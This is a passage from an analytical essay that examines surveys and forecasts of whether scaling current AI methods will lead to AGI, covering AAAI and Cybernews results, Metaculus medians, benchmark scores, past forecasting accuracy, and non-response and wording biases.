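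Luck is not a good explanation for the gap. If both groups had been random samples, and all 475 of AAAI's respondents had answered the question, the margin of error on the difference would be

1.96 × √(0.76 × 0.24/475 + 0.524 × 0.476/103) = 0.104

or about 10 points. It rises to only 12 points if 147 people answered AAAI's question. Something other than random error must account for most of the gap, but that something need not be a change of opinion.

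The difference in wording alone could explain why the AAAI and Cybernews surveys got different results. People who think today's methods need only incremental improvements could count as doubters in AAAI's survey but should not in Cybernews's.

How much this matters depends on how many of AAAI's doubters held (b), which AAAI didn't ask. If 30 out of every 100 respondents held it, the other 46 doubters thought AGI needed a major new idea or a different kind of method. The share who thought a breakthrough was needed would then have risen by about 6 points, from 46% in 2025 to 52.4% in 2026. If only 10 out of every 100 held (b), that share would have fallen by about 14 points, from 66% to 52.4%. The published figures are consistent with either change, and also with nobody having changed their mind.

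The AAAI and Cybernews surveys are also harder to compare because Cybernews offered a middle option, that current methods might be sufficient, and because the samples differed. North Americans made up 53% of AAAI's respondents and 21% of Cybernews's. Even if the questions had been identical, readers couldn't have told whether researchers' opinions had changed or different researchers had answered.

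### "Current approaches" did not stand still

Asking the same people AAAI's exact question again would not completely solve the problem, because "current approaches" meant something different by 2026. In early 2025, many respondents may have thought of reinforcement learning for reasoning as a new idea that had only just begun to supplement ordinary scaling. By late 2026, developers routinely used it to build their best models, so a respondent would naturally count it as current.

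A researcher's answer to whether current approaches are enough for AGI can change even if her view of what AGI requires does not, because current approaches now include training models to reason. Someone who believed in early 2024 that AGI required only large language models and some way of training them to reason would have said no then, but would say yes in 2026.

This can be put more generally. Let K be the set of methods that a researcher thinks AGI requires, and let M(t) be the set of methods in use at time t. She will say that current approaches are enough when

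K ⊆ M(t)

that is, when everything she thinks necessary is already in use. Developers add methods and seldom forget how to use old ones, so M(t) mostly grows. If K stays the same, her answer can change from no to yes as the years pass, but it can't change back.

The share of doubters could fall considerably without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that, of 100 researchers, 24 thought the methods of early 2024 were enough for AGI, 20 thought the only thing missing was training models to reason, and 56 thought AGI needed something else as well. If surveyed in early 2024, 76% would have doubted that current methods were enough. In 2026, with reasoning training now among those methods, only 56% would doubt it, even if all 100 still held the same views about what AGI requires.

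If the share of doubters stayed at 76% while the set of methods grew, then either the new methods were not the ones doubters thought were missing, or doubters had added to their list of requirements. Believers in scaling tend to suspect the second and call it moving the goalposts. But doubters can also add requirements because they have learned something. A researcher may not realise that AGI needs a certain kind of memory until she has watched a model that reasons well fail for lack of it.

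A survey team could avoid the ambiguity by naming the methods. For instance, it could ask whether the techniques behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, would produce AGI with enough compute and data, then ask the same about today's techniques. The first question would keep its meaning for decades. The difference between the answers would show how much researchers credited the methods developers had added since GPT-4.

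### Metaculus

The longest series of repeated answers comes from Metaculus, an online platform that combines its members' predictions into a community forecast. In January 2020, a member opened a question on when someone would announce the first "weakly general" AI system. Members can revise their predictions at any time. However, they are not a sample of AI researchers, and the question is about timing, not about whether scaling current approaches will produce general AI.

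The table gives the community's median date at several points. The first comes from Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023), the last from Metaculus's list of questions, and the others from saved copies of Metaculus's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020).

| Date of forecast | Median date for weakly general AI | Time left to wait |
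|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | January 2026 | 2 years 6 months |
| 22 February 2025 | 21 October 2027 | 2 years 8 months |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 1 year 9 months |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 1 year 8 months |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 2 years |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | 2 years 1 month |

As with AI Impacts, most of the movement came before reasoning models, and by far the biggest shift came before the table's first row. According to Lifeboat Foundation, the date forecast in July 2023 was about 25 years earlier than the one forecast in early 2020. Sarma and colleagues describe the same trend, with Metaculus forecasts shrinking from about 50 years away to about five, even for criteria that include robotics.

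Since then, Metaculus's forecast date has moved both later and earlier. It moved 21 months later between July 2023 and February 2025, although o1, o3 and R1 all came out in that period. There is no figure from between those two months, so it's impossible to say what effect the models had, but there was no lasting shift towards earlier dates. The forecast then moved six months earlier by the end of August 2025, and 16 months later between then and July 2026.

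#### Does a later date mean less confidence?

Part of forecasters' apparent loss of confidence between August 2025 and July 2026 was bound to happen. In August 2025 the Metaculus community gave a weakly general system a 25% chance of arriving by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. Each month that passes without such a system rules out some of the earliest dates, which moves the median of the remaining dates later.

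A rough calculation shows how far. Drawing straight lines between those three points puts the chance of arrival by 26 July 2026 at about 36%. The question was still open on that day, so a forecaster who had learned nothing else since August should have discarded that 36% and rescaled the other 64%. Her new median would be the date by which her old forecast had reached

36% + 64%/2 = 68%

which falls in about July 2029. The community's actual median was August 2028, nearly a year earlier. Straight lines are crude, and a curve that flattens after the median would give a date early in 2029, but that is still later than the real forecast. So the community probably became somewhat more optimistic over those 11 months, even as its headline date slipped by 16. Some members may also have left old predictions in place, in which case the community forecast would trail behind what active forecasters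 believed.

Metaculus has a harder question about the first "general" AI system, and its date has hardly moved. The median forecast was July 2032 in February 2025 and October 2032 in July 2026, so the expected wait shrank by more than a year in those 17 months. The median did fluctuate in between. Of two consecutive copies kept by the Longterm Wiki, a reference site, the first shows April 2033 on 26 February 2026 and the next shows September 2032 on 15 March. Since the median can move seven months in 17 days, not much can be read into a change of that size.

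Neither series shows what forecasters thought about scaling. In October 2025, the factors that members had listed on the page for weakly general AI included a war over Taiwan, delays in connecting data centres to the electricity grid, and export controls on chips. All of these affect how soon developers can get compute, and none affects whether compute would be enough. (Another, with 22 votes, was an AI enrolling at an art school in Vienna, which suggests that not everyone took the exercise seriously.)

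### Forecasters who moved in 2026

Changes in view are easier to track in named individuals than in a group whose members change. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* collects forecasts from people who had each published at least two precise dates, with ranges, for when AI will be able to do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than humans.

Most of them moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025 most changes were to later dates, and only Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, moved his earlier. Those who moved later included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027* with colleagues, and Amodei, whose company was selling reasoning models at the time. Between January and April 2026, everyone who published a new date moved it earlier. FutureSearch attributes Kokotajlo's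 and Lifland's change to rapid progress at Anthropic.

Reasoning models did not produce a lasting change in forecasters' views. Forecasters knew about o1, o3 and R1 throughout 2025 and mostly became more cautious, then changed direction within months when newer systems did better than they had expected. Forecasts that change this quickly probably reflect the latest releases more than any settled view about whether current approaches have a ceiling.

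The group is also small and unusual. FutureSearch's author says that most famous people in AI don't make or update specific predictions, and admits that some of the definitions match only loosely. People who publish repeated forecasts are likely to revise them more often than a typical researcher. The author also expected to revise the forecast in the same direction again, and noted that forecasters who can predict their next revision should already have made it.

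### Chollet, Sutskever and Karpathy

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, was one of the best-known doubters before reasoning models. In August 2024, a month before o1 came out, he argued in a keynote at an AGI conference that LLMs could not scale to general intelligence. He thought their apparent progress on weak points came from superficial fixes.

He supported this view with a test he introduced in 2019, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few examples of an unfamiliar rule, which the solver must apply to a new case. People find most of the puzzles easy, and memorised knowledge is little help. The best scores of OpenAI's GPT models rose from 0% in 2020 to just 5% in 2024.

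On 20 December 2024, o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the benchmark. In a statement that Willison (2024) reproduced, Chollet called this a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". He wrote that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model could, and that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating.

He changed his mind about what AI systems could do, but not about scaling. The Decoder later reported his view that scaling up pre-training, the main text-prediction phase, does not by itself produce flexible intelligence. He cited GPT-4.5, which was much larger than its predecessors but scored only about 10% on ARC, while people consistently scored above 95%. He credited the progress to "test-time adaptation", in which a system adjusts itself to a new problem while working on it. The Decoder also reported that he expected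 future systems to combine deep learning for recognising patterns with symbolic methods for structured reasoning. He could have answered "unlikely" to AAAI's question with equal conviction before and after o3.

Ilya Sutskever seems to have moved in the opposite direction. He co-founded OpenAI and worked on AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network that helped show how powerful larger neural networks could be. By late 2025 he was describing 2012 to 2020 as a period of research and 2020 to 2025 as an "age of scaling." Now, he said, "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers."

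Transformer quotes this alongside LeCun, as an example of leading figures who consider scaling a dead end, but Sutskever's words are milder. He didn't say that scaling had been a mistake, and he still expects researchers to use big computers. The remark fits (c) best, since he treats scale as something researchers already have and new ideas as what they now lack. He said it a year after o1, so the success of reasoning models evidently hadn't convinced him that continuing with current approaches would be enough.

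Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, is often cited as a third example because he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, after reasoning models had appeared, that AGI was about a decade away. Without an earlier estimate for comparison, however, this one doesn't show whether he had changed his mind. It is also an estimate of timing, which someone who believes (b) could give as easily as someone who believes (c).

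Karpathy has pointed out that the best models can solve complex mathematical problems and still struggle with "some very dumb problems". Brockman borrowed this idea of uneven abilities when he predicted "jagged" AGI within a couple of years, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. Karpathy concluded that AGI was about ten years away.

Marcus didn't change his view. In a keynote in October 2025, he argued that scaling laws are an observed trend, like Moore's Law, rather than a property of the universe, and that the trend had already begun to fade. He has made this kind of argument for more than two decades, and the many new models released in that time haven't changed his mind. That may be because his objection is fundamental enough to still apply to them, or because hardly any result would count against it.

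### What happened on the benchmarks

Scores rose quickly while opinions wavered. In May 2025, two months after AAAI published its report, o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the test it had done so well on. In July 2026, another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2.

Both camps can see a jump like that as decisive, for opposite reasons. Believers in scaling can say that scaling continued, since performance improved as developers used more compute for reinforcement learning and let models reason for longer. They can point to o3, which cut its errors on ARC-AGI-1 roughly in half, raising its score from 75.7% to 87.5%, by using 172 times as much compute with the same method.

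Ordinary pre-training kept improving too. Zvi reports in *AI #196*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, that OpenAI has published figures on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, has fallen over time. Brockman says that gains in pre-training make every later stage easier. A model that starts out more capable makes fewer mistakes when it learns by trial and error, so it learns faster. If he is right, reasoning models both add to the older kind of scaling and depend on it.

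Doubters can reply that progress required new methods. Their best evidence is GPT-4.5, a much larger model that lacked the new training and could do very little on ARC. On this view, the researchers who told AAAI that scaling was unlikely to be enough were right about the approaches they had in mind, and the later progress came from changing those approaches.

The comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 counts against (a), if (a) means only larger models and more text. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC's public practice puzzles and let it use a great deal of compute per question. But the gap between 10% and 75.7% is too big to dismiss on those grounds alone.

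It can't show whether (b) or (c) is right, because that depends on whether reinforcement learning for reasoning was an incremental improvement or a major new idea. The later jump on ARC-AGI-2 fits (b) a little better, because it came after reasoning models were established and without another change as visible as the arrival of o1. But two scores from different models, 14 months apart, can't show how much of the gain came from compute and how much from new techniques that OpenAI did not disclose.

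Developers may also have got better at training models for this kind of puzzle. Sarma and colleagues warn that benchmarks become less reliable as test material leaks into training data and companies optimise for them, and that models often saturate leading benchmarks within two years.

The mathematical results of November 2026 are harder to explain that way, because a model can't have been trained on a proof that didn't yet exist. Zvi reports that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge worked together to prove the Riemann Hypothesis. The first version of the proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and Anthropic later used Claude to cut it to 76,000. According to Zvi, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson responded to the results with repeated expletives in capital letters.

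Someone astonished in this way has changed their view of what AI can do, as Chollet did in 2024, but not necessarily their view of scaling. VentureBeat stresses that human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. Someone who thinks AGI needs a new idea could argue that current systems can't yet choose a problem or find an initial strategy alone, while a believer in scaling could expect the next few models to do both.

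## How accurate have AI experts been before?

AI researchers have been forecasting the field's progress since the 1950s, including which methods would lead to human-level AI and when particular results would arrive. Forecasts about methods are more relevant to whether scaling is enough, but few surveys have collected them. Forecasts of dates and test scores are much more common, and many have already turned out right or wrong.

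### Which methods would work

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire in 2012 and 2013 to people at a conference on the philosophy of AI, people at two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI society, and the 100 most-cited authors in AI. They received 170 responses from about 549 invitations. They first asked which research approaches "might contribute the most" to HLMI, in the older, looser sense that covers only most human professions.

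Respondents could choose any number of the 17 options, and on average they chose between four and five. The table shows the eight most popular and three others.

| Approach | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures (designs for a whole mind, with parts for memory, planning and so on) | 42.0% |
| Algorithms learned from studying the brain | 42.0% |
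| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Systems with a physical body | 34.9% |
| Methods that are currently completely unknown | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software) | 29.0% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |

Neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets, the main ingredients of scaling, came fourth, fifth and sixth. Müller and Bostrom don't report how many respondents chose all three, but 35.5% chose datasets, so at least 64.5% left out one or more.

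Developers have since built the leading general-purpose systems from this combination, and no system based mainly on a cognitive architecture has been nearly as capable. Judged by what has worked so far, the ranking was poor but not disastrous, because cognitive science received only about 14 more responses than neural networks, and anyone who chose both was mostly right.

These answers also shouldn't be treated as careful predictions. Müller and Bostrom asked the question partly to get people thinking about what HLMI would involve before they gave a date, and they write that the particular options "are not of much significance". Some answers are inconsistent, since about 30 respondents said that no method would ever contribute to HLMI, but only seven said that its probability would never reach 50%.

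The ranking could still turn out to be right, because the question was about reaching human-level AI, and researchers disagree about whether anyone has done that. If the last step depends on a kind of memory that cognitive scientists discovered by studying people, the respondents who chose cognitive science will look far-sighted. Those who chose unknown methods can point to the transformer, which didn't appear until 2017, but it is a neural network, so those who chose neural networks can also count it as a success.

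The people who favoured designs modelled on the mind in 2013 have not yet seen one lead the field. Most of the AAAI respondents who answered the reasoning questions in the 2025 survey made a similar judgement, that human-level reasoning would need to be at least half symbolic. The 2013 group's experience is a reason to hold the newer view a little less firmly.

### Dates that came too early

The most famous failed forecasts are from the field's first two decades. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) traces many of them to their original sources. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion in 1997, thirty years after that deadline. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978.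 By 1970 he had moved his estimate for an "ultraintelligent machine" to 1994, give or take ten years.

Other well-known examples are less reliable. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it. Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. But in the same passage he expected people to keep their greatest advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser concludes that the early hype was real but that people often exaggerate it.

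#### Michie's poll

A survey from the same period gives a more balanced picture. In 1973 the AI researcher Donald Michie published a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. The respondents estimated how long it would take to build a computing system with adult human intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27% said 20 years or less, 32% said between 20 and 50 years, and 42% said more than 50.

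The poll took place in 1972, so the first group's deadline passed in 1992 and the second's in 2022. If nobody had built such a system by 2022, nearly 60% of respondents were too optimistic, and the other 42% could still be right. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that the median answer, 50 years, was longer than the median in almost every survey since. Researchers in 1972 had already seen the first wave of predictions fail, and they seem to have become more cautious.

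The poll is hard to score more precisely. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that the original article gives few details about the method and leaves unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself. Respondents appear to have had only five possible answers, so someone who thought 35 years most likely may have had to choose 20 or 50. They also don't seem to have stated how confident they were, so a scientist who thought human-level AI by 1992 was slightly more likely than not is scored the same as one who was certain of it, despite making a much smaller mistake.

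#### Always about twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, the earliest from the 1950s. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. About a third of the predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after they were made, so those made decades apart can't all be right. By 2012, 15 of the 95 predictions had already failed.

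Another often-cited claim from the paper, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, came from a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column in their spreadsheet. They thought it recorded whether the forecaster was an expert, but it recorded whether the prediction rested on expert authority instead of, say, a model or an argument. Some people, including Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

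Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by field. Overall, 36% of predictions put AI 10 to 25 years away. The share was 54% among researchers who worked specifically on AGI and 27% among other AI researchers. The data are sparse, but AGI researchers seem to be the most likely to predict AI in about twenty years.

The mistake does not affect another part of the paper, in which Armstrong and Sotala argue that experts judge best when a task repeats often and they learn quickly whether they were right. Forecasters of human-level AI have neither advantage. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish insight from "grind", which is progress through hard work and money. People can often estimate how long grind will take, but insight is harder to predict. Mathematicians, for example, rarely try to predict when someone will solve a famous open problem. A forecast based on trends in computing power is sound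 only if AGI requires no new insight, so the forecaster has to decide whether current approaches are sufficient before calculating a date.

#### Public statements and surveys

Most of the predictions in that collection are things people chose to say in public, and such people tend to give early dates. AI Impacts removed duplicates and doubtful entries, which left 65 predictions. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports that all six made before 1980 gave a shorter wait than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability of that would be

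(1/2)^6 = 1/64

or 1.6%. So the early optimism was probably real, even though the evidence for it is just six statements. AI Impacts also compared later public predictions with surveys of similar people. The surveys gave dates that were later by something like a decade, probably because people with exciting views are keener to announce them.

This bias is a reason to discount the dates given by company leaders, who also choose when to speak. Their most specific recent forecasts can't be scored yet. Amodei's Davos deadlines are January 2027 for software development and January 2028 for scientific research. His earlier remark that AGI "could" arrive in 2026 is very hard to prove wrong, since it can be true even if AGI doesn't arrive that year.

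### Benchmarks that rose faster than expected

Recent forecasts about test scores have mostly erred in the other direction. The best-documented case is the 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) questioned superforecasters and specialists. Of its 172 questions, 38 had answers by mid-2025. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to four AI results that later happened.

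| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups gave each of these four results less than a 50% chance. Anyone who underestimated language models in general would have been wrong about all four, so the errors are not independent and are closer to one large surprise than to four.

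The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found the same tendency in its LEAP panel. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers questions the panel answered between 20 November and 20 December 2025. One was about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best system to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time FRI published the results, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%, matching the median forecast for 2030.

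The error is smaller than it sounds because the section had few problems. According to a reader's comment on FRI's article, there were 15, of which each of the previous best models had solved one and GPT-5.2 solved five. A forecast of 14% therefore meant about two correct answers. The problems also change over time. GPT-5.2's score was for the third-quarter 2025 set, and FRI warns that scores on later sets could be lower. Even so, the question will resolve at 33% or more, and FRI concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

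The AI Impacts surveys also ask about milestones, such as when AI will write a *New York Times* bestseller. In 2016, researchers gave this an even chance of happening by 2059. When Zhang and colleagues asked in 2019, researchers gave it an even chance by 2034. Nobody has yet shown that either date was right, but two forecasts of the same event, made little more than three years apart, can't both be good if they differ by 25 years.

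#### A group that came close

People who forecast a set of 2025 results for the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, did much better. They were invited to make their forecasts around the time OpenAI announced o3. Most of the 421 participants who claimed any experience in AI had five years or less. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, so they expected much faster progress than AI Impacts' respondents did. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

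| Benchmark | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts were nearly exact for two benchmarks, too low for two and too high for one. They were less accurate outside the benchmarks. The forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

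These forecasts covered a single year, while FRI's tournament asked people in 2022 about results up to three years away. That probably explains part of the difference, but it can't explain all of it, because the LEAP panel was also looking only about a year ahead when it gave its 14%. The AI Digest's participants volunteered after seeing an invitation on X or in an AI newsletter, so they may have followed benchmarks more closely than LEAP's economists and policy researchers. Their results show that it is possible to forecast benchmarks well over short periods, but not that the typical AI researcher does so.

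### Specialists against superforecasters

FRI's tournament allows a direct comparison between specialists and people with a record of accurate forecasting. On AI the specialists clearly did better, although neither group did well. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome. For an event that happened, the penalty is

(1 − p)²

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave it. The penalty is 0 for someone who was certain it would happen, 0.25 for someone who said 50%, and 1 for someone who was certain it wouldn't. Across the four AI results in the table, the specialists' average penalty is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Someone who knew nothing about AI and answered 50% each time would have beaten both. This is a little unfair to them, since the four results all happened and a forecaster who was too confident about everything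 would also score well.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the specialists' advantage disappears over all 38 questions. The two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

Specialists forecast faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and specialists 600,000. The AI specialists may have known more about AI, or they may have had the usual optimism of people who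 work on a technology, which happened to be closer to the truth in their field.

Individual participants of both kinds also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming nothing would change and extending the current trend. FRI thinks the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but even the median did not beat the extended trend. This might encourage believers in scaling, since much of their case consists of extending trends, although the trends in the tournament ran for two or three years towards measurable results and nobody has a measured trend that ends in AGI.

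### Can anyone score a forecast about scaling?

Forecasters have underestimated AI progress before, which is a good reason to be wary of confident doubts about it. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did. Given this record, when a respondent calls it "very unlikely" that scaling will produce AGI, the true probability could be much higher than the phrase implies.

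A person can forecast benchmarks accurately and still be wrong about what they lead to. In the AI Digest survey, participants who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast faster gains on benchmarks than those who expected it later, and the two groups were about equally accurate. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, who expects AGI early, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how far they think benchmark scores reflect progress towards HLMI, which cannot be determined from the scores. FRI likewise found no relationship between how accurate people were on its short-term questions and what they believed about long-term risks.

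Researchers don't seem to closely connect progress on specific tasks with progress toward human-level AI. Between 2016 and 2019, they moved their predicted date for an AI-written bestseller 25 years earlier but barely changed their date for human-level AI.

The tournament will produce one result about AGI in 2030, when the Forecasting Research Institute checks whether Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Specialists gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he has affirmed it, the specialists' forecast will have been more accurate than the superforecasters', but the question tests only when AGI arrives, not whether scaling alone produced it.

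No one has yet scored a forecast about whether scaling current approaches is enough to produce AGI, and doing so will be difficult. Doubters would clearly be wrong if a developer built AGI just by enlarging the systems that existed when the doubters were surveyed. If the developer had also added new techniques, as developers do every year, both sides could claim to have been right. Believers are even harder to prove wrong, because they can always say that the systems aren't big enough yet. The statement in the 2022 NLP survey allowed for any compute and data that could come to exist this century, so we may not know until 2100 whether the 83% who rejected it were right.

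## How much should these surveys change your mind?

Readers have no scored forecasts about scaling, so they have to judge the 76% figure by who answered, how respondents understood the question, whether they formed their opinions independently, and what they know about training large models.

### The people who didn't reply

A survey suffers from non-response bias when the people who answer differ in opinion from the people who don't. AAAI's response rate is unknown, but suppose it was 10%, the same as in AI Impacts' most recent survey. Of every 1,000 people invited, 100 would have answered, and 76 of those would have doubted that scaling would be enough. Doubters could then make up anywhere from 7.6% of the 1,000, if none of the other 900 shared their doubt, to 97.6%, if all of them did.

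The table repeats the calculation for other response rates.

| Response rate | Lowest possible share of doubters | Highest possible share of doubters |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3% | 99% |
| 10% | 7.6% | 97.6% |
| 15% | 11% | 96% |
| 50% | 38% | 88% |
| 80% | 61% | 81% |

The first row is realistic, because the UCL survey had a response rate of 4%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. When 76% of respondents are doubters, the response rate must be at least 66% to guarantee that most of the people invited are doubters. Müller and Bostrom got 31%, which is high for this field.

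These limits assume that a reader knows nothing at all about the people who stayed silent, and the extremes are hard to believe. For the true share to be 7.6%, all 76 doubters among the 1,000 must have answered, along with only 24 of the 924 believers. It is more useful to ask what a moderate difference in willingness would do. If a doubter was k times as likely to answer as a believer, then

doubters ÷ believers in the whole group = (76 ÷ 24) ÷ k

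If doubters were 1.5 times as likely as believers to answer the survey, the true share of doubters would be 68%, and if they were twice as likely, it would be 61%. If believers were 1.5 times as likely as doubters to answer, it would be 83%.

AI Impacts has made the most serious attempt to measure how people who respond to these surveys differ from those who don't. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues took random samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't, and looked up their gender, region, citations, employer and the year they began their PhD. People in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee, women 66% and people in Asia 84%. Most of these characteristics had little connection with respondents' forecasts. The main exception was that people who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than everyone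 else, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

This test compares people's backgrounds, so it would miss a bias caused by researchers refusing to answer because they think the subject is silly. AI Impacts has some evidence on that too. Of the people who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit because of the topics. Respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of very advanced AI gave a median risk of 5% for human extinction or something similar, the same as the whole sample, so enthusiasts for the subject didn't produce that result.

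A reader who commented on a post by Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI hadn't opened the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the questions and declined to answer because he thought many of them were written from the viewpoint of people who fear that AI will destroy humanity. Some questions also required respondents to assume that HLMI would one day exist, which he doesn't think every researcher accepts. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from funders associated with effective altruism, a movement that has campaigned about the danger of AI destroying humanity.

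Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't answer emails from strangers who want her to do more work. She guessed that junior people would be over-represented among the respondents. AI Impacts' finding about highly cited authors supports this, and Zhang and colleagues also found that their respondents had published less influential work than the people who didn't reply.

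Grace replies to the critics that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so most people couldn't have known what they were refusing. She also says that funding for such surveys is easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular donor. In 2024 the team let people who declined explain why. Only 12 did, which is too few to settle anything, and two of them mentioned objections to what this kind of research might lead to.

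Most of this criticism concerns the questions about extinction and applies less to questions about dates or methods. The AI Impacts survey is also much better protected against non-response bias than AAAI's, which let respondents choose their topics and came with no published comparison of those who answered and those who didn't. If k is between about 0.6 and 2, the true share of doubters in AAAI's community is between 61% and 84%. Doubters are still a majority across that range, but choosing the range for k requires a judgement about people who never gave their opinion.

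### The same question in different words

Even if everyone had answered, the result would depend on the question's wording. AI Impacts has measured how large that effect can be by randomly assigning respondents to different versions of its questions. Any large difference between versions is therefore unlikely to come from differences between respondents.

The best-known inconsistency is between the forecasts of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job. On that reasoning, full automation should come no later than HLMI, but respondents in every round of the survey have put it decades later.

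Grace and colleagues don't know why the two questions produced different answers, but they point to some differences between them. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents considered four occupations, including surgeon and AI researcher, and then named a job they expected to be among the last that machines could do. This may have made them think about the hardest cases. Only the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have estimated when employers would replace their staff, although both questions included instructions to consider feasibility, not adoption. Even Sarma and colleagues, who study these forecasts professionally, describe the full-automation date as one that requires economic deployment.

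Even with the same definition, the format of the question can change the forecast a lot. In 2023, respondents who named a year for each probability of HLMI put the 50% date at 2040, while similar respondents who gave a probability for each year, in the same month, put it at 2057. AI Impacts doesn't know which format is more accurate and gives them equal weight.

One AI Impacts question came close to the subject of scaling, but its wording may also have confused people. The team's 2024 preprint reports it, though the later journal article leaves it out of the main results. Respondents estimated how much progress AI research would have lost if the past decade had brought only half as much of some input. They thought that halving the fall in the cost of computing would have done the most damage, and that halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms would have done the least. But the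 estimates for the different inputs were fairly close together, which counts against the idea that cheap computing was the main cause of progress. Suspiciously many answers were also 0% or 100%. It is hard to believe that anyone thinks halving a decade's algorithmic progress would have made no difference, and the team suspects that people misunderstood the question.

No survey team appears to have tested the wording of a sufficiency question in this way. A team could easily do so by asking half of the respondents to judge "scaling up current approaches" and the other half "continuing to improve current approaches". If the results differed by 30 points, readers would know that much of AAAI's 76% came from the phrase "scaling up". Until someone runs this test, readers have to allow for a wording effect of unknown size, and the results for AGI dates suggest that it could be large.

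### 475 opinions, or ten?

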